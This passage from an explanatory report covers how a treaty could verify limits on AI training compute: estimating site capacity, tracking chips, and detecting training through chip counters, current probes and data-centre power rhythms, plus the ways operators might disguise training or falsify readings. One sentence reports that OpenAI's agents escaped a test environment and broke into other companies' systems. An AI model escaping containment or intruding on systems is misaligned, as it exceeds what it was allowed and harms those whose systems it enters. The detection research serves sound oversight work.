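maximum speed = 71,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

training compute = 7.1 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is only what the site could train, because its buildings, cooling units and substation would look the same if the chips had spent all 90 days answering users' questions.

The estimate also depends on the assumed utilisation and chip efficiency. At 100% utilisation, which no real training run achieves, the total would be 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips that did twice as much arithmetic for the same power would double either figure, and satellite images do not show which chips are inside. Under the original assumptions, a 1.2-gigawatt site could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half days.

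The 100 MW site would have fallen below the American reporting threshold for clusters, since its maximum speed is less than 10²⁰ operations per second. Yet it could have passed the threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, in about 40 days. Over a year it could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, so an operator could exceed 10²⁶ with about 11% of the site's capacity. To rule that out, a verifier would have to account for about 89% of the chips' available time.

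An upper estimate is most useful when it falls below the limit. A 10 MW site would need more than a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a verifier might choose not to monitor it. Scher and Thiergart warn against excluding small sites too readily, because developers are getting better at distributed training, which splits one run among several data centres. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might take part. On the assumptions above, it would draw 7 MW and perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Seven such sites could together exceed 10²⁶ in that time, if slow connections between them did not leave their chips idle for much of it.

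### Following the chips

Because small, secret sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors could record each one as it left the plant and check that it stayed where its owner said it was. Cameras could do that check at inspected sites.

A chip's replies to servers around the world could also help prove where it is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

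Chip tracking has to be nearly complete. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 97% of them, the missing 30,000 would need only about 42 MW of power and could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Broken chips or poor records might explain some of the gap, so inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms.

Sales records would be less useful in a country that made its own chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy with a licence, while China tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there.

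### Lessons from nuclear verification

Baker and colleagues see the nuclear record as evidence that rivals can cooperate when they face an extreme shared danger. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements relatively quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

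Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, and an AI treaty could make refusal a violation in itself. A verifier would then not need to prove what had happened inside a closed data centre. But the rule would have to define which requests were reasonable, or the two sides could end up in a dispute like the one over X-ray imaging at Votkinsk.

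Scher and Thiergart describe several difficulties that have no close nuclear equivalent. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2029, and a fixed cap would gradually stop restraining anyone. The neutron benchmark for the SS-25 did not become outdated in this way, because the amount of plutonium the missile's warhead needed did not fall each year. Highly capable AI systems might also help a state defeat the monitoring.

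Violations also differ in how long they last. A banned missile remains a violation for as long as it exists, so inspectors who miss it one year may find it the next. But a banned training run may be over in three months, after which the chips can return to permitted work while the finished model remains on a drive. Unless someone kept reliable records during the run, later inspectors would have little to find.

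Secrecy is a problem in both fields. An AI company, for example, may fear that inspectors will steal its model or code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests running sensitive checks in neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. These centres would serve the same purpose as the information barriers for warheads, and raise the same worries about tampering.

### Governments and companies in late 2026

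Some of the pressure for a way to slow AI development has come from the people building it. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the number of signatories at 1,224 and notes that they asked for preparations but not yet for a slowdown.

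That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so companies that want to slow down have a reason to want limits they can verify.

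The US and Chinese governments have agreed to much less. In September they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

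The incident channel is more like the missile launch notices of 1988 than a limit on weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might have nothing to pass on. A notice could also get lost within the government that received it, as Norway's did in 1995.

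At Shenzhen, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Outsiders would find this very hard to verify, since an attack would look much the same whether a person or a program had ordered it. Trump announced on 20 November that the two had also agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details about the guardrails or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

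Under an accord with the White House, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The published milestones set no limit on training compute. The auditors could still gain experience with the records needed to verify such a limit, but China would have little reason to trust auditors hired by American companies.

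## Telling training from inference at the chip

A verifier who has counted the AI chips at a site still needs to know how much of their time goes into training. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but they differ in how much arithmetic each piece of text needs and how much data the chip moves to and from its memory.

### Forward pass, backward pass and update

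Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Inference consists only of forward passes, in which the chip runs tokens through the model's layers to predict what comes next. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

Training also begins with a forward pass, after which the chip compares the prediction with the correct answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Each layer requires two multiplications, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One is for the layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter per token. With the two from the forward pass, training takes about six, three times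 as many as inference.

The chip then updates the parameters once per batch of text. A batch can contain many thousands of tokens, so the update adds little arithmetic per token. But the chip has to read and rewrite every parameter it is training, and the speed of its memory limits how fast it can do this.

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two stages of inference. During prefill, the chip processes many tokens of the user's prompt at once, and its arithmetic units are busy. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Prefill closely resembles the forward pass of training, so a test that separates training from decoding may still misclassify prefill as training.

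### Why energy does not settle the question

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that energy fundamentally constrains anyone trying to hide training. They write that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that an operator could remove the difference only by giving up weight updates. This is roughly right per token, but a monitor that does not know the number of tokens measures only power over time, and a busy chip can draw the same power during training or inference.

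Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and draws 700 watts while working on a model with 14 billion parameters:

| | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 28 billion | 84 billion |
| Tokens per second | 14,300 | 4,800 |
| Energy per token | 0.05 joules | 0.15 joules |
| Power | 700 watts | 700 watts |
| Energy per day | 16.8 kWh | 16.8 kWh |

Training and inference differ by a factor of three in energy per token, but their power draw and total daily energy use are identical. To use this difference, the verifier would need a token count it could trust, which would normally come from the operator.

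In practice, inference often draws less power than training. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's cloud data centres that found this. Decoding helps explain the gap, because the chip's arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. But the gap reflects how companies usually run inference, and a service that mostly reads long documents might draw about as much power as training.

The energy needed for one operation also varies with the numbers the chip is multiplying, the format in which it stores them, where in memory they are, and the chip's voltage (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The operator controls all of these factors, which a power meter doesn't measure, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same power trace.

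Rahman and Tajdari's own results also count against a simple energy test. They calculated how much arithmetic each of 286 configurations that involved no training did per byte of data moved from memory. For 101 of them (35%), the figure fell within the range for training. They had chosen difficult cases, so the share at an ordinary data centre could be lower. They concluded that a monitor has to look at how measurements change over time. In the version of their classifier meant for real use, the stage that separates training from inference does not use absolute power levels.

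Numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, is another unreliable clue. Developers often convert a finished model to lower precision because it then runs faster. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. But many models run inference at 16 bits, and developers can do much of the arithmetic in training at 8 bits, so the ranges overlap. The operator also chooses the format, and Kimpson and colleagues note that an outside meter cannot detect it. Scher and Thiergart list precision among several speculative differences between training and inference, and warn that a state could easily fake many of them.

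### Nine built-in counters

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that measure some of their activity. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way between the chip and its host computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the chip or reveal any parameters, training data or code. None of the nine records numerical precision.

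The two researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, including averages, variability and any regular rhythm in the power. They fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a window shows training.

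The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs held out from fitting. It flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training and 3.1% of the others. About 97% of its alarms were correct, partly because most runs in the data set were training. If only 1% of the windows at a monitored site contained training, about one alarm in four would be correct at the same two rates.

A held-back run could still have repeated a workload the classifier had learned from. When the researchers held back every run of an ordinary workload, average accuracy was still 97.6%. After learning from eight GPU models, the classifier was also at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary workloads on the ninth. When it learned from only one consumer GPU, its accuracy on data centre chips was often below 50%. A verifier would therefore need examples from a range of chips, but not necessarily from every model it monitored.

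Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they disguised training and then improved the classifier in response. The classifier detected an average of 92.2% of training disguised in ways it had not learned from. Detection fell to 43–87% in the hardest cases, where the evader could study the classifier's inner workings.

A detection rate of 43% per window, the lowest figure, may not be enough to catch a training run, even one that lasts for months and gives the verifier many thousands of windows. If each window had an independent 43% chance of raising an alarm, the run would almost certainly be caught, but a disguise that works in one window will probably work in the next. The 43% is also an average over three versions of one disguise, so it could include a version that usually escapes, and an evader would use that version throughout.

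Training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more even when disguised. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the traffic between chips. This is encouraging because the training runs a treaty would limit need thousands of chips. However, their largest test used eight GPUs in one machine, and their inference runs did not include serving many users at once, which is a large part of what a commercial data centre does.

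### Who controls the counters

These detection rates apply only if the operator cannot falsify the counters. Software on the operator's own computers reads them, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) adds that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. A better classifier would not solve this, because it would be analysing false data.

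Rahman and Tajdari accept the problem and name three safeguards. The monitor would need counter readings that the operator could not alter, a secret key in the hardware to sign them, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant readings and monitoring software of this kind do not yet exist.

The counters are therefore most useful today when the suspect does not control the host computer. A cloud company could use them to check whether a customer was training a model on rented chips, because the company runs the host computer. A government checking a rival's data centre lacks this advantage because the rival runs the host computers there.

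Under START I, each side could check the other's telemetry tapes against its own recordings of the broadcasts. A power meter could partly check a chip's counters in the same way. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop GPU with readings from a smart plug at the wall and found a correlation of about 0.9 across 13,571 pairs of measurements. The plug also measured power used by the rest of the computer, which the GPU's counters missed. But the plug could check only one of the nine counters, and an operator might falsify the other eight.

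### A current probe outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to measure electric current. The probe responds to the changing magnetic field around the cables and needs no software on the chip. It provides only one measurement instead of nine, but they sampled it ten million times a second.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings. Some were of 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The rest were of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier first separated AI work from other work, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training", the largest group, would have been right 55% of the time.

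The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, a step that inference lacks. During the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic units are busy and the current stays fairly steady. During the update they mostly wait for memory, so the current fluctuates even less and more of the signal is at low frequencies. The classifier used no absolute measure of current, so its success came from patterns like this one, not from higher energy use during training.

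The equipment could also be much slower. Almost all of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 samples per second.

In 680 further recordings, the researchers disguised training in four ways. They tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned only from the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the update raised this to at least 98%. They had set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had not used to set it.

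Disguising the work cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported slowdowns. A run that would normally take 90 days would take between 125 and 290 days on the same chips, giving other forms of verification more time to detect it. The delay would deter a company in a close race more than a state willing to accept it for secrecy. Scher and Thiergart thought that a well-funded state could tolerate training 20% more slowly, which is not far from the 28% at the low end of this range.

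Inspectors would also need access to the hardware to install the probe, and someone would have to make sure that nobody tampered with it afterwards. A site with 71,000 chips, like the 100-megawatt example, might need tens of thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that verifiers will rarely get such close access and will more likely have to rely on meters for a rack or a whole building.

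Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill. This made training and inference harder to tell apart, because each model did the same forward passes in both, but it left decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer, untested. Their results also did not carry over reliably to someone else's recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two of their published classifiers on his own recordings from the same model of chip. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training flagged all of his prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it, but missed one of his hidden training runs completely. Kimpson used different sampling settings and a much smaller model, which may explain some of this. A verifier would face similar differences at every new site.

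### Checking chips against their declared work

Kimpson's method needs no examples of training. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that inspectors could record the power draw of an operator's permitted workloads and later look for deviations. In November 2026 Kimpson published a test of this idea using 23.4 hours of electrical current measurements from one H200. He fitted a model only to prefill, decoding and idle time, and had it flag everything that looked different from these.

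The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways. The false-alarm rate was 0.6% on decoding and 0.1% on idle time. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training that he scored, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

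One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 8,000 an hour at a site with 71,000 chips. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, and the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. The verifier could reduce the burden by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. But a harmless change might do the same, for example if the operator started serving a new model before inspectors had recorded it.

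An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Harmless non-AI work kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time, and it also flagged a run that did all the work of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate and may have an innocent explanation. The monitor suits a treaty under which operators must declare every workload, because undeclared work would need an explanation whether or not it was training.

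The method also depends on a complete and honest set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle periods, so the mistake was obvious. But if the reference includes training, the monitor can miss hidden training, and the verifier may not notice. Inspectors who rely on warhead templates face the same problem. References may also need frequent renewal. In a small side test, a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes of decoding flagged 29% of decoding on other days.

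Kimpson tested only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, far smaller than a leading model. He did not adapt his hidden runs to evade his detector, and he did not include the type of disguise that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies. His results are a good reason to test the method on a cluster, but they do not show how well it would work against a state.

### When neither the host nor the chip is trusted

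A verifier that can't trust the chip or its host computer, and can't attach a probe, can still send the chip a problem and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues tested four kinds of problem. Three are calculations that each compete with other work for a different part of the chip, so the answer comes late if that part is busy. For example, a problem made of large matrix multiplications takes longer when a language model is using the same circuits.

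The fourth is a test of memory. The verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data and later, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs that data. If the operator has moved it to the host computer to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit beside the data and caused a visible delay.

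These tests can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training. The competing workloads in the experiments were all language models running inference, so there were no training runs for comparison. The researchers also did not measure false-alarm or detection rates. The memory test would interfere with permitted inference because it would leave only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes free. It would work better for chips that a treaty required to be idle.

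An operator might also run the verifier's check on a different chip from the one being checked. Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that did the calculation, but these differences do not identify the individual chip, so an operator could substitute an undeclared H100 for a declared one. The verifier would therefore still need a reliable count of the operator's chips.

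### Reinforcement learning

Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs, and neither do Gargiulo and Kulp. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training runs were supervised training and fine-tuning, some of it spread over several GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of fine-tuning, and Kimpson's training runs were also fine-tuning.

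The published detection rates may therefore not hold for reinforcement learning, which is now an important part of training leading models. Chips that run the backward passes and updates would probably still look like chips in ordinary training, although these studies did not measure them. The chips that generate the attempts are harder to tell from inference chips because they perform only forward passes, and developers can run them separately from the chips that do the updates.

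Suppose a developer's training run uses 8,000 chips to generate attempts and 2,000 to update the model. A perfect classifier would correctly label the 2,000 as training and the other 8,000 as inference, but a verifier who counted only the chips labeled as training would miss 80% of the chips in the run. Kimpson's method might not help, because generating attempts could closely match inference the operator had declared.

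The effect on a treaty depends on what the treaty limits. Under a ban on all training, finding the 2,000 chips would be enough to reveal a violation. Under a cap on training compute, the verifier would also need to know how much of the apparent inference had fed the updates in order to estimate the run's size. Measurements from single chips cannot show this, so the verifier would have to find out where the generated text went, for example by tapping the network between the two groups of chips or checking the operator's records of which outputs it had sent to customers.

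## Detecting training from a data centre's power draw

The main weakness of chip counters is that a data centre's operator can falsify them. A power meter on the supply cable avoids this because the verifier can own the meter, choose its specifications and seal it against tampering. A site would also need far fewer meters than current probes, because a few meters could cover every cable into the building.

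To detect training, a verifier has to look at how a data centre's power draw changes from moment to moment, because the total draw does not show whether the site is training AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and notes that a load of this size does not even identify a site as an AI facility.

### The iteration cadence

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips finish one iteration before any of them starts the next. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and much less while it waits for the exchange, so the site's power draw rises and falls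 about once a second. This rhythm is called the iteration cadence.

Estimates of how far power falls when chips pause differ widely. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's draw drops by 80% almost instantly. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes an average drop of 30%, with computing taking up 55–80% of each iteration. If 50,000 chips drawing 700 watts each paused together, an 80% drop would cause a swing of 28 MW, and a 30% drop would cause one of 10.5 MW.

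Inference has no such shared rhythm. Users' requests arrive at unrelated times, and the software adds and removes requests at every step of generating text, so the length of a step keeps changing. Processing new prompts adds short bursts of power at random moments. The power draw therefore varies over a broad range of frequencies, with no lasting peak at any of them.

Synchronous and unrelated work produce equal power swings on a single chip, but the difference grows with the number of chips. If N chips each swing by 200 watts in step, the total swing is N × 200 watts. If the chips vary independently, their rises and falls partly cancel, and the typical total swing is only √N × 200 watts. For 10,000 chips, that is 2 MW for synchronous work, 100 times the 20 kW for unrelated work.

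In practice the gain would be smaller, because the power draw of chips running the same copy of a model also varies together. If the 10,000 chips served users in groups of eight, they would form 1,250 independent groups, and their typical combined swing would be 8 × √1,250 × 200 watts, or about 57 kW. The ratio would be about 35 instead of 100.

### Tracking a line that wanders

A steady rhythm appears in a power record's spectrum as a narrow peak at one frequency. But the rhythm of a real training run drifts, because every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network can slow the run by tens of percent for seconds to hours. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency can therefore miss a training run whose peak shifts.

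In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues follow the line with a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It has five steps:

1. Cut a five-minute power record into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. The search covers 0.3 to 1.7 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), divided into 23 bins that are 0.0625 Hz apart.
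3. Compare each bin with the median bin in the same frame, so that a general rise in the site's power does not look like a line.
4. Find the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that stays on the strongest bins without jumping around much.
5. Compare the path's score with a threshold.

The score is

V = (1/n) × max [ Σ ln(S(kⱼ, j) / M(j)) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here n is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the path's bin number in frame j. S(kⱼ, j) is the spectral power in that bin, and M(j) is the median spectral power across the 23 bins of frame j. The first sum runs over all the frames and is larger for paths that stay on strong bins. The second runs from the second frame onwards and subtracts a penalty λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, for every bin the path moves between frames. "Max" means the highest value over all possible paths.

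Suppose a line is five times as strong as the median in every frame, and the path has to move ten bins in total to follow it. Each of the 36 frames contributes ln 5, or 1.61, so the score is (36 × 1.61 − 10) / 36 = 1.33, which is above the threshold of about 0.91 used in the main tests. Kimpson and colleagues show an example inference record that scored 0.73, below the threshold. That score is still well above zero because the method always finds a best path, even if the path only links random peaks.

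A computer can find the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. For each of the 23 bins in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends these paths to the next frame. This shortcut is the Viterbi algorithm, which gives the detector its name, the Viterbi tracker.

### Detection rates and meter requirements

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated sites where one job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. That job was training in half of the records and inference in the other half. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest of the workload in both cases. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the records without the large training run would exceed it.

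The tracker detected every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a line at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% at a drift of 0.4 Hz, so reliably detecting runs with a drifting cadence required following the line as it moved.

To achieve this, the meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second covers one complete cycle of a 1 Hz cadence, so the high and low phases cancel. In general, averaging over τ seconds leaves this fraction of a swing at frequency f:

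fraction left = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging a 1 Hz power swing over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it. The tracker's detection rate was 94% with half-second averaging and 32% with full-second averaging. Reading the meter once a second gave a similarly low rate of 33%, because the readings kept falling at nearly the same point in the cycle.

The minimum of two readings a second also depends on the meter not filtering out faster variation. Without a filter, a fast oscillation shows up at a false, lower frequency. This helps the tracker find cadences above 1 Hz but could also cause false alarms. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a 14.7 Hz oscillation from backup power equipment at a data centre in Virginia. A meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would record it as 0.7 Hz, well inside the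 search band. A filtered meter that took at least 3.4 readings a second would avoid the problem and still cover the whole band.

Many utilities already have such meters, in the form of grid instruments that report 30 or 60 times a second. According to NASPI, a North American grid-measurement group, these instruments are highly effective for monitoring slow oscillations. Utilities also often compare planned and actual power use, but over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which is far too slow. A verifier could not simply rely on a rival state's utility for the data, however, and a site with its own generators might bypass the grid. The verifier would need meters on every source of power, including those generators.

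### A full day of observation

If each five-minute window had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a compliant site would set off about three a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They calculate each window's p-value, which is the share of 5,000 training-free windows that scored at least as high. They then convert each p-value to a factor of 1/(2√p), keep a running product of the factors over the day, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 1,000.

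A window gets a factor of 5 if its score is one that only 1% of training-free windows reach, so five such windows in a row are enough to set off an alarm. At a compliant site the factor averages 1, and long runs of high factors are rare. In a simulation of 2,000 compliant sites, three set off an alarm within a day.

The researchers also tested eight ways an operator might hide training from the meter. Seven left at least three-quarters of the windows detectable. In the strongest case, 73% of windows escaped detection, but the tracker still caught 87% of the runs within a day. Longer monitoring would have caught few of the other 13%, because the combined evidence against nearly all of them was not growing.

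The operator in that case needed 93% more compute to train the model to the same loss, a measure of its prediction errors. On the same chips, a 90-day run would take about 174 days. But the 93% figure comes from a model with 30 million parameters, and the increase could be larger or smaller for a leading model. Someone may also find a way to hide training that needs less extra compute than the eight methods tested.

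### Other loads with a regular cycle

An alarm from the tracker means that something at the site is drawing power in a regular cycle, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model:

- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that cycles up and down
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts
- a program that calculates the changes to a model's parameters but never applies them
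- a program that carries out every step of training and then discards the update

Three classifiers that used the tracker's score or other features of the power record each labelled at least 97% of the records from each of these loads as training. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because any test of the power record will give the same result for two activities that produce the same record. Similarly, a missile's plume can reveal the type of rocket but not the warhead.

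Few operators would run training and throw away the results, but many process large batches of text overnight or run bulk evaluations of a model, and either might produce a regular cycle. The chips' own power controllers are a smaller concern. The researchers measured a controller cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz on a single A100, but controllers on different chips should not be synchronised, so the combined swing from N chips would grow only with √N.

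A verifier could record the regular cycles of each site's equipment in advance and discount them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But it would then be less able to detect training at the same frequencies. It would also need the operator's help to study the equipment.

If a treaty permitted small training runs, the tracker could raise an alarm for a permitted run as well as a banned one. The verifier would then have to find out what had been running, and would need separate evidence, such as the site's energy use, to determine the run's size.

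### Power smoothing

The swings that help a verifier are a problem for electricity companies, because they can build up and damage equipment if their frequency matches a natural frequency of a long transmission line or a turbine shaft. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, considers three remedies: giving chips extra work while they wait, building a minimum power level into the chips, and putting energy storage in the racks. In the study's simulation, a minimum set at 90% of a chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Storage wastes less energy but requires more hardware. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that spreads an 80% drop in power over 30 seconds or more, which would leave little of a one-second cycle for an outside meter to detect.

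Some grid companies are starting to require data centres to smooth their power draw. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits the swings of each large site to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. An operator may therefore have a good reason to remove the evidence the verifier is looking for.

A large run could meet that limit and still be detectable. At a 100 MW site, a 10 MW swing would be 10% of the load, while the simulated meter's noise was about 0.5% of its average reading. Kimpson and colleagues found that removing half of the swing at the cadence lowered detection by at most two percentage points. When they removed 90–100% of it near 1 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%. They did not simulate storage that flattened the load completely, which would leave no cadence to detect.

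The verifier could respond by placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still swings. It could also meter the storage itself, because a battery that cancels the cadence has to charge and discharge at the same frequency. Either would work well if the storage served a whole building or a row of racks. If every rack had its own storage, the verifier would need many more meters, closer to the operator's equipment, and would lose much of the advantage of measuring at the supply cable. A treaty could make this easier by requiring operators to declare their smoothing equipment and leave room for a meter between it and the chips.

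### Runs without a one-second rhythm

The tracker searches for a cadence between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it does not cover iterations longer than about three seconds. Choukse and colleagues write that power swings can be tens of seconds apart, depending on the scale of the job. The verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames.

Training does not have to be synchronous either. In asynchronous training, chips update the model without waiting for one another, so they may have no common rhythm. Choukse and colleagues note that such methods can make models less accurate or slower to train, which helps explain why developers of large models mostly use synchronous ones. Even so, Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to explore less synchronous methods to protect the grid, which would weaken the signature if it succeeded.

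Kimpson and colleagues did not test truly asynchronous training. The closest they came was a simulated run whose cycle drifted and slipped. Their three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of its records, but that run still had a cycle they could detect. They did not simulate reinforcement learning either. If only some of a run's chips did the updates, only those chips might have a training cadence, and the signal at the meter would be correspondingly weaker.

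### Measurements from real sites

These detection rates all come from simulated power records. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements of chips and data centres. Ko and Zhu could not test it against measurements from the newest AI sites because none were public.

The model of inference is less well supported. Kimpson and colleagues built it from what is known about how companies serve users, and have not compared it with measured power. They deliberately made inference noisy by simulating a single copy of a model, which should make detection harder than at a site where the variations of many independent copies average out. But a real inference service might have a regular cycle that their simulation lacks, which would raise the false-alarm rate above 1%. A verifier would need to reset the threshold at each site, using records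 from times when it was sure that nobody was training.

The best published evidence that the cadence exists at scale comes from Choukse and colleagues. They recorded power during a large production training job on racks of H100s and found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. That range is consistent with the simulated cadence of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, but extends beyond the tracker's search band on both sides. They measured at the racks, so their data don't include the effect of the rest of the building's equipment, and they did not publish a matching record of inference. Their data therefore support the detection rate more than the false-alarm rate.

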